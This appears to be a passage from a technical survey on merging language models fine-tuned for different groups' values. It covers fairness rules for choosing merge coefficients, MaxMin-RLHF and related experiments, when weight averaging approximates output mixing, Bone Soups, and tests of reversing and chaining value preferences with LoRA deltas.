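That equivalence depends on the shape of the Pareto front. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers typically assume a closed and convex set of possible scores, so that exactly one bargaining solution exists. The front in the example bulges outwards, so it meets this condition. If the front of a real family of merges dips inwards, some merges on it do not maximize any weighted sum of scores, and the egalitarian choice may be one of them.

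### How developers set merge coefficients now

In practice, developers usually look for coefficients that preserve what each model can do. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), a survey, describes searches that use evolutionary algorithms or Bayesian optimization. *SLIM* (2026) treats the problem as a search for the coefficients that maximize any chosen measure. Its experiments use the unweighted mean of scores in several skill domains, which is a utilitarian rule with equal weights, though applied to skills rather than groups' values. SLIM's simpler design tests 36 mixes of eight models. A developer could have each group score those mixes and then apply any of the rules above to the results.

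No published method appears to use an egalitarian or bargaining rule to set the coefficients for merging groups' value-specific models. The closest is *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), which applies bargaining to experts, the specialised parts of a single network. Its best version predicted words in a standard collection of Wikipedia text better than the other merging methods it was compared with, but that test doesn't measure fairness between people.

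The mathematics could carry over to groups, however. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) treats each small training step Δθ as something for tasks to bargain over. If g_i is the direction in which task i improves fastest, its gain from the step is the dot product g_i · Δθ. Up to scaling, the bargaining solution is

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{g_i \cdot \Delta\theta}$$

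A task that would gain little from the step gets a larger coefficient. In principle, the same formula could set the coefficients for groups in a merge. But it treats gains as proportional to the change in the weights, which is reasonable for a tiny step and much less so for a whole delta.

*MPO* (2025) comes closer to applying a fairness rule to model merging. It starts with models already trained on single objectives and uses the max-min rule to choose how much each counts. But it combines the models' policies, not their weights.

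### Training for the worst-off group

Most of the experimental evidence comes from training one model under a fairness rule instead of merging several. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty and colleagues begin with their impossibility result. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference, by that group's own standard, between the best model for it alone and the model trained on everyone's pooled choices. Their theorem gives a lower limit for the gap of group u:

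$$\text{gap}_u \ge C\,\varepsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)$$

Here η_u is the group's share of the feedback, ε_u measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C combines constants from the training setup. With two groups, ε_u is the same for both, so the limit for a 20% minority is four times the limit for the 80% majority.

The theorem explains why pooling serves small and distinctive groups worst, but it doesn't show that max-min is the remedy. No single model can match two different tailored models, and the egalitarian merge in the worked example also leaves each group 0.25 short of its ideal.

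The method has two stages. Developers often don't know who belongs to which group, so the first stage sorts users by their choices. With the number of groups fixed in advance, it assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats these two steps. The second stage finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, trains the policy a little on that group's reward, and repeats.

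In a small experiment, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and the remaining 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, and neither group cared about the quality the other wanted. The experiment shows that pooling preferences can leave a minority's wishes unmet even when meeting them would make the majority little worse off.

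Chakraborty and colleagues ran a harder test in their larger experiment, which used Tulu2-7B and the three opposed pairs of preferences from *Personalized Soups*, such as friendly and unfriendly answers. This time one model had to serve both sides of a pair. They simulated the users with GPT-4. On the expertise pair, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's when the groups were equally large. At a ratio of two to one, its accuracy for the minority was 48.8%, which is below chance, and at ten to one it was 42%.

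The next table averages the win rates against the original Tulu2-7B over the three pairs, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training | Win rate, first group (%) | Win rate, second group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Single reward, groups equally large | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| Single reward, first group twice as large | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| Single reward, first group six times as large | 55.0 | 48.0 |
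| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0 | 45.4 |

Max-min training did about 12 points better for the second group than the most lopsided single-reward model. But the users behind the max-min model were evenly divided, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where its lead is 4.3 points for one group and 1.4 for the other. The test used only 50 prompts, so gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

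One model gained with both sides of each pair, which is also odd because an answer can't be both friendly and unfriendly. Part of the gain may therefore reflect better answers in general. All these preferences are about the style of an answer, and no actual group of people took part.

Max-min training also has a practical weakness, because it uses only the worst-off group's rewards at each step. *APPA* (2026) warns that learning can stall once that group improves. APPA instead gives every group a weight that rises when the group's past rewards have been low. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method returns to a plain average. On one test, its final fairness index was at least 0.999 out of 1. But the index measures only how equal the groups' rewards are, so a model that served every group equally badly would also score 1.

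### Keeping the parties apart until the rule applies

Zhong and colleagues ask how much data a developer needs to apply a fairness rule when the groups' rewards are unknown. In their first example, half the population scores three answers A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons are tied for every pair, so a single reward model trained on them would not rank B above A or C. The utilitarian sum is also the same for all three answers. With a separate reward model for each half, both the egalitarian rule and the Nash product select B.

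Tossing a coin between A and C would also give each half an average of 0.5, so B wins only because Zhong and colleagues exclude random choices in this part of their analysis. Excluding them is reasonable if people dislike a chatbot that contradicts itself from one conversation to the next.

Their method estimates all the parties' rewards together, on the assumption that the parties differ along a few shared dimensions. It then judges each policy by the least favourable rewards that still fit the data, and selects the best policy by the chosen rule. With high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times

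$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}$$

Here n is the number of comparisons per party, d is the number of features that describe an answer, r is the number of shared dimensions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Quadrupling the data halves the limit. The middle term shrinks as the number of parties M grows, because every party helps to identify the shared dimensions. The same limit holds for the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules, so developers can't justify choosing a plain average by arguing that the alternatives need more data.

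In a simulation with 24 artificial parties in three clusters, Zhong and colleagues varied the data from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Their Nash method came closer to the best policy than any alternative at every data size. Models trained on pooled comparisons stayed far from the best policy however much data they had, even when every party counted equally. The policies trained for Nash welfare also did better than the pooled ones by utilitarian and egalitarian standards.

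These results come from small numerical problems, not language models, and they assume that everyone's party is known and that people answer honestly. Zhong and colleagues also give a lottery-based method for preferences that no score can represent. One example is majority cycles, which *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) analyses.

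### When groups' scores are not comparable

The most serious objection to these rules is that a score of 0.6 from one group may not mean the same as a 0.6 from another. The rules differ in how comparable the groups' scores must be.

| Rule | Does multiplying one group's scores change the choice? | Does adding a constant to one group's scores change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | It can | No |
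| Egalitarian | It can | It can |
| Product of the raw scores | No | It can |
| Nash bargaining | No | No, since the disagreement score moves too |

In the worked example, doubling all of group 2's scores lowers the population-weighted coefficient from 0.8 to 0.67, which helps group 2. It also raises the egalitarian coefficient from 0.5 to 0.73, which hurts group 2 because the group now looks better off than it is. Two developers who score in different units could make opposite mistakes about the same people.

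Adding a constant to every score can change which model has the highest product. Reward models can't learn this constant from people's choices, because under the Bradley–Terry model those choices depend only on differences between scores, so any constant fits the data equally well. Zhong and colleagues have to fix one by assumption and acknowledge that another value may produce a different policy. Of the two models from the start of the section, the lopsided one scored 0.9 and 0.1, for a product of 0.09, and the even one scored 0.4 and 0.4, for a product of 0.16, so the even model wins. Adding 1 to every score changes the products to 2.09 and 1.96, so the lopsided model wins. With a large enough constant, the product ranks models in the same order as the sum.

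Nash bargaining avoids both problems because it uses only each group's gain over the disagreement point, and comparing answers can provide those differences. However, it ignores how strongly one group feels compared with another. In the Pell Grant example, suppose that the chatbot leaves out the grant when the groups don't agree. Any mention of the grant then puts the well-off majority below its disagreement score, so bargaining rules it out, even though the sum of the groups' scores favours it.

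In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) use only each person's ranking of policies, which avoids comparing scores. Doubling a person's rewards changes the best policy for the sum but not the best policy for that person, so nobody can detect the doubling from the person's behaviour. A person's quantile for a policy is the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better than that one. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a quantile of at least 1/e, or about 37%, and that no higher guarantee is possible in general. Their max-quantile rule looks for the policy whose lowest quantile is highest.

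The researchers tested the rules in a simulation of inspectors who can monitor at most one of five warehouses at a time. Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses, and the penalties for incidents were scaled differently for each person. The researchers put everyone's results on a common scale before calculating the Gini index in the table, which measures inequality, with 0 meaning perfect equality.

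| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.202 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.213 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.063 |

In Alamdari and colleagues' simulation with ten people, the egalitarian rule (leximin) produced outcomes no more equal than the utilitarian rule did. It helped whoever had the largest penalties, and these depended on an arbitrary scale. Anyone who applies max-min to raw reward scores risks the same problem. But the simulation favours rules that ignore scale, because the researchers drew the scales at random. If larger penalties had reflected greater harm, ignoring them would have been a mistake.

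In the worked example, a merge's quantile is λ for group 1 and 1 − λ for group 2, so the max-quantile merge is λ = 0.5. Another rule that Alamdari and colleagues discuss, the proportional veto core, lets any x% of the people veto x% of the options. Group 1 can then veto every merge with λ below 0.8, and group 2 can veto every merge with λ above 0.8. This leaves only the merge with population weights, which is an argument for those weights that doesn't require comparing scores. Both results assume that equal steps in λ are equal shares of the options, and a coefficient need not match the influence it gives a group.

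### Who counts as a group, and how much it can demand

Every rule in this section takes the list of groups as given. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the basic trade-off in defining those groups, which is that very small ones provide too little data while large ones hide differences among their members. Ordinary research involves such decisions. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), for example, the marital-status groups combine divorced, separated and widowed respondents, and the training data treats each group's most common answer as preferred and every other answer as rejected, even one that a large minority chose.

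How developers divide people into groups can change the result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose developers split group 1 in the worked example into four groups of 20% each, all with the same preferences. A sum that counts groups equally moves from 0.5 to 0.8, and unweighted Nash bargaining moves from 0.63 to 0.78. The egalitarian rule stays at 0.5, because copies of a well-served group don't affect the minimum. But under this rule, separating a dissatisfied faction from a larger group can give that faction control of the outcome. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no weighting helps people whom the developers left out altogether.

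Max-min can give a small group this much control because it ignores group size. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves a version of this for the problem of choosing whose preferences to collect. As its welfare measure approaches max-min, the optimal allocation becomes the same for any positive subgroup weights.

To see what an extreme group could gain, let group 2 penalize any departure from its own model k times as heavily, so that R₂ = 1 − kλ². The egalitarian coefficient is then 1/(1 + √k). At k = 4 it is 0.33, and both groups score 0.56. At k = 9 it is 0.25, and both score 0.44, which is worse for group 1 than the reference model. These results hold whether group 2 is 20% of the population or 1%. The population-weighted sum also changes with k, but less when group 2 is smaller. At k = 4, its coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.5 if group 2 is 20% of the population, but only from 0.99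 to 0.96 if it is 1%.

Bargaining limits the damage, since no group ends up below its disagreement score, but a group still benefits from being hard to please. At k = 4, the unweighted bargain moves from 0.63 to 0.40, and group 1's score drops from 0.86 to 0.64. If k is above about 12, no merge leaves both groups better off than the reference model, so the bargain fails.

An egalitarian can accept these results when the demands are sincere. If a merge deeply offends a small religious community, the community's low score is a reason to accommodate it. But a developer sees only reported preferences, and Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that a party can gain from misreporting under procedures like theirs. The max-quantile rule would keep the coefficient at 0.5 whatever group 2 claimed, so group 2 would score 0 if k really were 4.

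One compromise is to maximize the average while guaranteeing every group a minimum. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proves that, in its setting, suitable weights can meet any feasible set of subgroup requirements and keep as much average utility as those requirements allow. In the original example, guaranteeing group 2 a score of 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.71. Group 1 then scores 0.91, and the average per person is 0.83, only 0.01 below the maximum. The guarantee lowers the average so little because the scores change smoothly with the coefficient.

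## When an average of weights is a compromise between behaviours

The fairness rules choose among merges by how the groups score them, and the worked example assumed that these scores change smoothly with the coefficient. But the coefficients control how the models' weights are averaged, while people judge the merged model's behaviour. Output mixing compromises between behaviours directly by taking a weighted product of the separate models' predictions. Averaging weights approximates this product under some conditions, mainly that fine-tuning has not changed the models' weights much.

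### What happens when the changes are small

Write z(θ) for a model's logits, the raw scores for each possible next token at some point in an answer. If a delta is small, the logits change almost in proportion to it:

$$z(\theta_{\text{ref}} + \delta) \approx z(\theta_{\text{ref}}) + J\delta$$

The matrix J holds the rate at which each logit responds to each weight. Putting a merge into this formula, with coefficients that add up to one, gives

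$$z\Big(\theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \delta_i\Big) \approx z(\theta_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \lambda_i J\delta_i \approx \sum_i \lambda_i z_i$$

where z_i stands for the logits of model i. Averaging the deltas therefore averages the logits. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the merged policy is

$$\pi_{\text{merge}}(t) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(t)^{\lambda_i}$$

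This is what output mixing computes at each token, but the developer has to run only one model. If the coefficients don't add up to one, the reference model also enters the product, with an exponent of one minus their sum. For example, two coefficients of 0.3 give it an exponent of 0.4.

Rame and colleagues prove a related result by expanding two models' predictions around the merged weights. The first-order terms cancel in the weighted average, and the remaining error shrinks with the square of the distance between the models, so halving the distance cuts the error to about a quarter.

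The proof works whether "predictions" means logits or probabilities, although averaging logits gives the product, while averaging probabilities is equivalent to choosing between the models by coin toss. The difference is negligible for models that are close together. If they give an answer probabilities of 60% and 50%, the coin toss gives it 55.0% and the equal-weight product gives it 55.1%. If they give it 99% and 50%, the coin toss gives it 74.5% and the product 90.9%. When models disagree this much, a merge behaves like the product only if the logits stay linear in the weights all the way from one model to the other, which the proof doesn't establish.

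Rame and colleagues also print summaries of a news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi, written by merges of a model trained for completeness and one trained for faithfulness. As the coefficient for faithfulness rises from 0 to 1, the summaries generally get shorter. They still include the response of the United Nations and the American embassy at 0.7, but not at 0.8. Small changes in probability can thus add up to a sudden change in what the model writes. At coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, the summary also gives a death toll of nine, which appears in neither original model's summary. This is compatible with the product rule, under which a wording that is fairly likely under both models can become more likely than either model's most probable wording.

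### Where the approximation breaks down

Because a network's output can curve as its weights change, averaging two models that behave identically can produce one that behaves differently. For example, suppose a network has one input, x, and two weights, a and b, and its output is y = a·b·x. One parent has weights (1, 2) and the other has (2, 1), so both double their input. The merged model has weights (1.5, 1.5), so it multiplies its input by 2.25.

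For any two parents of this kind, the merged multiplier is the average of the parents' multipliers minus (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4. In the example, a₁ − a₂ is −1 and b₁ − b₂ is 1, so the merged multiplier is 0.25 above the average. If the parents are ten times closer, at (1.45, 1.55) and (1.55, 1.45), the error is a hundred times smaller, at 0.0025. Language models multiply weights from successive layers in much the same way. Shi and colleagues' counterexample to soups uses the same effect.

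The approximation also gets worse as the number of models grows. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, trained 20 small models on different rewards and found that the models' weight changes were nearly at right angles to each other. Suppose N weight changes are exactly at right angles and each has length 1. An even merge then has a weight change of length 1/√N, while the average squared distance between the merge and its parents, which governs the error from curvature, is 1 − 1/N.

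| Models merged | Length of the merged delta | Average squared distance to the parents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

With ten models, the merge keeps less of what each one learned, and errors are more likely. This fits earlier findings, cited by Hamidieh and colleagues, that averaging adapters works less well as the number of models increases. Adding the deltas instead of averaging them would keep each model's change at full strength, but it would also move the merged weights further from the reference model, where the linear approximation is less reliable.

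Averaging the LoRA factors B and A separately, instead of averaging their product BA, can give the wrong result even when the models behave identically. For example, if two adapters have single-number factors, (1, 1) for the first and (−1, −1) for the second, both add 1 to the weight. Averaging the factors gives (0, 0), which adds nothing, while averaging the products gives the correct update of 1.

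Flipping signs is the simplest case. Multiplying B by any invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged, so infinitely many pairs of factors give the same adapter. Two groups that fine-tune the same reference model from different random adapter weights could easily end up with factors that don't correspond. Developers can avoid this problem by computing BA for each adapter before averaging. The exact average of four adapters with r = 4 may need an adapter with r = 16, but adding it to the frozen weights makes the model no larger or slower.

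### When a soup is nearly the best model available

A merge can match the product of its parents and still fall short of the best model for a given user. Rame and colleagues prove that their two hypotheses hold approximately under conditions that are easiest to picture as a landscape, with the weights as the position and the reward as the height:

- Each reward is quadratic. It forms a smooth hill with one peak, and the height falls with the square of the distance from the peak. Fine-tuning on that reward reaches the peak.
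- The rewards have co-diagonalizable Hessians (a Hessian is the table of a surface's curvatures). The hills can have different steepness, but their steep and shallow directions line up.
- The weights stay close together. Most smooth surfaces look quadratic over a short distance, but not over a long one.

The first hypothesis, linear mode connectivity, follows from the shape of the hills, because the ground between two points on such a hill is never lower than the straight line that joins them.

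The second hypothesis, that no attainable model beats the soups, holds exactly if each hill falls away equally in every direction. Let η_i be the steepness of reward i and μ_i the weight that a user gives it. The best model is then a soup with

$$\lambda_i \propto \mu_i \eta_i$$

If two rewards matter equally to the user but one hill is four times as steep, the best coefficients are 0.8 for the model at the steeper peak and 0.2 for the other. A step away from the steeper peak loses more reward, so the soup should stay nearer to it. In the worked example in the section on fairness rules, the best coefficient equals the population share because the two hills are equally steep.

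The steepness usually varies by direction. The ideal mix then needs a different coefficient for each weight, but a soup applies the same coefficient to all of them. Rame and colleagues give an upper bound on the resulting loss in terms of M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness for any single weight. The table applies their formula to two models that each score 1 on their own reward and 0 on the other's, for a user who values both rewards equally.

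| M | Best soup | Most that any model could score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Choosing one of the two models at random would score 0.5, so the soup does better in every row. But the guarantee that nothing much better exists is strong only when the hills have similar shapes. Rame and colleagues expect M to be larger for more diverse rewards, which would weaken the guarantee for groups with opposed values. They suggest estimating the steepness for each weight and setting separate coefficients, though this is hard to compute for networks with billions of weights.

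The proof's conditions are also idealised. Developers often stop fine-tuning before the reward peaks, and a reward model's score may keep rising well outside the region where a quadratic approximates it accurately. The proof explains why soups can work, but it doesn't show that a particular merge will.

### Training the starting models on mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, respond to the shortfall by changing the models that go into the soup. They illustrate the problem with a model that has two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

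$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The first reward peaks at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). For a user who values both equally, the best model is (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6. Averaging the two peaks equally gives (2, 0), which has a lower average reward of −3.5.

Most of that gap comes from the coefficients. The second hill is steeper, so a plain soup does better with about 0.29 of the first model and 0.71 of the second. It then scores −2.86, which recovers about 70% of the loss. The remaining 0.26 is the part that no plain soup can recover, because the best model doesn't lie on the line between the two peaks. (Rame and colleagues' formula allows a loss of up to 0.62 in this case.)

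Xie and colleagues train "backbone models", each on a mixture of all the rewards with one weighted most heavily. In the example, one backbone model is trained with reward weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the other with 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging the two equally gives about (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly the best model. The backbone models are closer together than the two peaks, so the merge interpolates over a shorter distance.

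The user's preference weights then need converting into merge coefficients. If the backbone models use a 60–40 and a 40–60 mixture, a user who wants 60–40 gets the first model alone. A user who wants 70–30 gets coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, and one who cares only about the first reward gets 3 and −2. Anyone with a stronger preference than the backbone models were trained for gets a merged model outside the line segment between them, which linear mode connectivity does not cover.

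The method did better than plain soups on every trade-off tested. The table gives the hypervolume (higher is better) for three of them, with LLaMA-2-7B as the reference model.

| Trade-off | Plain soup | Output mixing | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Two measures of a good summary | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

The gains were smaller on answering questions from given texts, where the trade-offs were between factuality, relevance and completeness. The smallest gain was from 0.82 to 0.86 on one pair of these qualities, and the largest was from 0.28 to 0.35 on another. When Xie and colleagues kept the backbone models but used the user's weights directly as coefficients, the result was worse than a plain soup on one of the three pairs, so converting the weights into coefficients matters as much as training the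 backbones.

Their method also ends by multiplying the merged delta by up to 1.5, with the factor chosen on validation data. This step improved the helpfulness and harmlessness results, so some of the lead may come from a larger delta rather than from better starting models. All the scores come from reward models or GPT-4, and they measure qualities of answers, not the values of groups.

The approach has a political drawback for groups. Because each backbone model trains on everyone's rewards, no group can train its own model on private feedback and contribute it later. With a 60–40 mixture, even the model nominally closest to one group puts 40% of its training weight on the other group's rewards.

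The same table provides a rough test of the first-order argument. Plain soups and output mixing have almost the same hypervolume on all three trade-offs, and Xie and colleagues describe their fronts as similar in shape, as we would expect if averaging weights nearly averages logits. But two methods can share a front and still respond differently to the same coefficients. In Shi and colleagues' equal mixture, the soup leaned more towards helpfulness than output mixing did, so the merge can't have matched the product closely. A soup may therefore be a reasonable compromise even if its balance between values differs from the one its coefficients specify.

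### How the training method affects the merge

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) later offered a proof, in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, that existing methods for several objectives can miss the Pareto front. They count rewarded soups among these methods. Like Shi and colleagues' theorem, the proof shows that bad cases exist but not how common they are. Their alternative trains one model to maximize a main objective while keeping the others above set minimums, so it doesn't use merging.

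Experiments suggest that how well models merge depends heavily on how developers trained them. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) compares merges of models trained by reinforcement learning with merges of models trained to imitate sample answers. It uses the TIES merge rule, which drops small weight changes and sets the direction of the rest by majority. On one task, the imitation-trained models lost between 17.7% and 35.6% of their performance after merging. The models trained by reinforcement learning ranged from a loss of 4.6% to a gain of 0.4%, and the advantage held for three reinforcement learning algorithms. These results concern skills, and the difference between the two kinds of training may not carry over to values.

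Much of the work on merging values uses DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and so does not exactly match either method. Hamidieh and colleagues tested DPO, but they combined the models' outputs rather than their weights. They compared the combined outputs of models each trained on a single reward with the output of one model trained by DPO on the weighted sum of those rewards. Most of the rewards were simple measures of text, such as readability, formality and variety of vocabulary, and the models had only 0.6 billion weights.

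With models trained by reinforcement learning, the product was closer than the reference model to the directly trained model for all 32 combinations of rewards. With DPO, it was closer for only 13 of the 32, although it still earned a similar reward. So even a merge that exactly reproduced the product might not behave like a model trained on everyone's combined preferences. The derivation of the product assumes that each model is optimal for its reward, and DPO on a fixed dataset may leave models further from that optimum.

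The same study warns against judging conflict by the weights alone. The 20 models' weight changes pointed in nearly 20 independent directions, but their effects on answer probabilities varied along far fewer directions, about half as many as the rewards did. Two deltas at right angles can therefore change behaviour in the same way, so the angle between two groups' deltas is a poor measure of how much the groups disagree. This is consistent with the first-order formula, since J can turn very different deltas into similar changes in the logits.

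A more direct check is to run the merged model and its parents on the same prompts and measure the KL divergence between the merge and the weighted product of the parents. The developer needs to run all the models only during testing. The prompts have to include the contested questions, because the groups' models will mostly agree on general ones. Kim and Lee found that divergence from the individual parents rose sharply after their merge, but this measure is harder to interpret, because even a perfect compromise must differ from parents that disagree.

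### Equal coefficients and unequal influence

As in output mixing, equal coefficients in a merge don't guarantee that groups have equal influence, even where the linear approximation holds. Each group contributes λ_i Jδ_i to the logits, so a group with a larger delta usually moves the merged model further.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to choose answer A or answer B. Group 1's training raises the logit of A by 3 relative to B, and group 2's training lowers it by 1. Group 1's model chooses A 95% of the time, and group 2's model chooses it 27% of the time. An even merge raises the logit by (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so it chooses A 73% of the time. A developer could therefore report equal coefficients of 0.5 for a model that clearly favours group 1.

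A delta can be large because a group feels strongly, but a weaker KL penalty or closer agreement among the group's raters can also enlarge it, just as they can give a group more weight in output mixing. More data, longer training, or a reference model that started further from the group's views can have the same effect. A small delta can mean that the group had little data or that the reference model already suited it.

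The simplest correction is to rescale every delta to the same length before merging. If length is proportional to effect in the example, both groups then move the logit by the same amount in opposite directions, and the merged model chooses A half the time. Rescaling assumes that equal distances in weight space produce equal changes in behaviour, which needn't be true, because the logits respond far more to some directions than to others. It also assumes that every group should have the same influence. If a group was already content with the reference model, lengthening its small delta would exaggerate a minor preference or amplify noise.

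Developers could instead equalise the change in behaviour by measuring each model's KL divergence from the reference model on a common set of prompts and rescaling the deltas until the divergences match. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the delta's length, so a model with a quarter of the other's divergence needs its delta doubled. The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. A religious minority's model might differ from the reference model only on questions about religion. Its average divergence over general prompts would then be small, so rescaling would make it dominate the merge on those questions.

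Hamidieh and colleagues rescale for a different purpose, to restore the overall strength of a mixture. When the models' changes are weakly correlated, they partly cancel in the average. For two equally strong, uncorrelated changes, the correction multiplies the even average by 1.41. On the simple text measures, the corrected mixture achieved 83% to 100% of the reward gain from direct training, but the correction helped little with rewards that the existing models didn't cover. The correction applies to outputs, and multiplying a merged delta by 1.41 would have the same effect only while the logits stay linear in the weights. The multiplication itself moves the weights further from the region where that holds. Rescaling the mixture also leaves the balance between the groups unchanged.

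Rame and colleagues' formula does the opposite of equalizing influence, since it gives a larger coefficient to the reward that falls more steeply away from its peak. That is right for maximizing a weighted sum of scores, but the steepness depends on the units of the scores, so the formula still requires a way to compare scores between groups.

None of these corrections makes a new merge possible, as long as the coefficients don't have to add up to one. Doubling a delta and merging it with a coefficient of 0.3 is the same as leaving it alone and using 0.6. Rescaling is therefore an indirect way to choose coefficients, and a developer can choose them directly by having each group score a range of merges on the questions it cares about. The scores would also reflect any error from curvature, which a developer can't detect from the lengths of the deltas.

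## Whether a merged model keeps a consistent order of values

Each group's scores can measure how well a merged model serves that group, but not whether the model's choices are consistent with each other. A model that puts honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should also put honesty above autonomy, a property called transitivity. If it chooses autonomy over honesty instead, its choices form a cycle. The groups then have no order of values to inspect or agree on, and the value that prevails depends on which two conflict in a user's question.

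### Reversing one preference and chaining two

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) tested whether adding weight changes preserves a consistent order of values. They had GPT-4o write 12,000 short dilemmas, 4,000 for each pair of three values: honesty, justice and autonomy. In one, a teenager learns that a younger sibling has been lying about homework and must either tell the parents or keep the secret. Each dilemma has two options, one for each value in the pair, and the model being tested answers with a single letter. A second language model checked the dilemmas and proposed edits to about a third of them. The researchers used Google Translate to produce Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese versions. The study concerns abstract values, and no groups of people took part.

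Agarwal and Choudhury fine-tuned two small open models, the 1-billion-weight and 3-billion-weight versions of Llama-3.2, with LoRA adapters. Before training, both models chose almost at random and often picked the first option. After training on one stance, such as honesty over justice, they picked the intended option in at least 98% of the test dilemmas. Models trained to imitate the intended answers also scored above 90% on dilemmas that people had written.

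The next step was to reverse a stance without further training. Subtracting the whole delta from the reference model produced garbage, because the delta also holds what the model learned about following instructions. Agarwal and Choudhury therefore separated the two parts:

1. They took two models trained on opposite stances for another pair of values and averaged their deltas. The opposed preferences should cancel, which leaves the instruction-following part, δ_instr.
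2. They removed from the honesty-over-justice delta, δ, everything that lies along δ_instr. The remainder is the preference part:

$$\delta_{\text{pref}} = \delta - \frac{\delta \cdot \delta_{\text{instr}}}{\lVert \delta_{\text{instr}} \rVert^2}\, \delta_{\text{instr}}$$

3. They added the first part to the reference model and subtracted the second, with coefficients γ₁ and γ₂ chosen on validation dilemmas:

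$$\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \gamma_1 \delta_{\text{instr}} - \gamma_2 \delta_{\text{pref}}$$

In a made-up model with three weights, the two opposed deltas are (1, 0, 0.3) and (1, 0, −0.3), so their average is (1, 0, 0). If the honesty-over-justice delta is (0.8, 0.4, 0), its preference part is (0, 0.4, 0). Subtracting 0.5 times this preference part from 0.5 times the average gives a new delta of (0.5, −0.2, 0), which keeps the instruction-following and reverses only the preference.

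The reversal worked. Agarwal and Choudhury compared each reversed model with one fine-tuned directly on the reversed stance. The larger model reached at least 96% of the directly trained model's accuracy in most cases (other passages of the paper give 97% and 98%). Its lowest result was 85%, for honesty and justice in Hindi. The smaller model reached at least 93% for the pair of justice and autonomy and at least 80% for the other two pairs.

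The method starts by merging two opposed models with equal weights, which *Personalized Soups* never tried. The successful reversals suggest that the merged model can still follow instructions. But Agarwal and Choudhury use it only as an intermediate step and don't report how it answers the dilemmas on which the two original models disagree.

They then tried to chain two preferences. Adding the preference part for honesty over justice to the one for justice over autonomy should give a model that puts honesty above autonomy, but the combined models chose almost at random, even after an extensive search for better coefficients. The paper describes this result but gives no table of scores.

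### Why the chain may have failed

Suppose fine-tuning had given each value its own direction in the weights: h for honesty, j for justice and a for autonomy. The preference for honesty over justice would be h − j, and the preference for justice over autonomy would be j − a. Their sum is h − a, the preference for honesty over autonomy, which should follow from the other two. If the three directions were equally long and at right angles, the angle between the first two preferences would be 120°.

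Agarwal and Choudhury measured angles above 80° between the preference vectors, which they describe as nearly at right angles. If all three vectors are at right angles to each other, the sum of any two has no component along the third, so we would expect near-random choices. Each adapter seems to have learned a rule for one kind of dilemma rather than how the values rank in a common order.

Training did not push the adapters toward a common order of values, because the three stances in the dataset form a cycle: honesty over justice, justice over autonomy, and autonomy over honesty. The models learned each stance about equally well, so high accuracy on single pairs is not evidence of a consistent order.

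The angles are weak evidence by themselves. Two random directions among millions of weights are almost always close to 90° apart, and Hamidieh and colleagues found that deltas at right angles can still change behaviour in similar ways. The combined model's near-random choices between honesty and autonomy are better evidence, but they don't prove that it contradicted itself. If it still chose honesty over justice and justice over autonomy, its indifference between honesty and autonomy was incoherent. If it had also lost those two preferences, it was consistent but useless. Agarwal and Choudhury don't report which happened.

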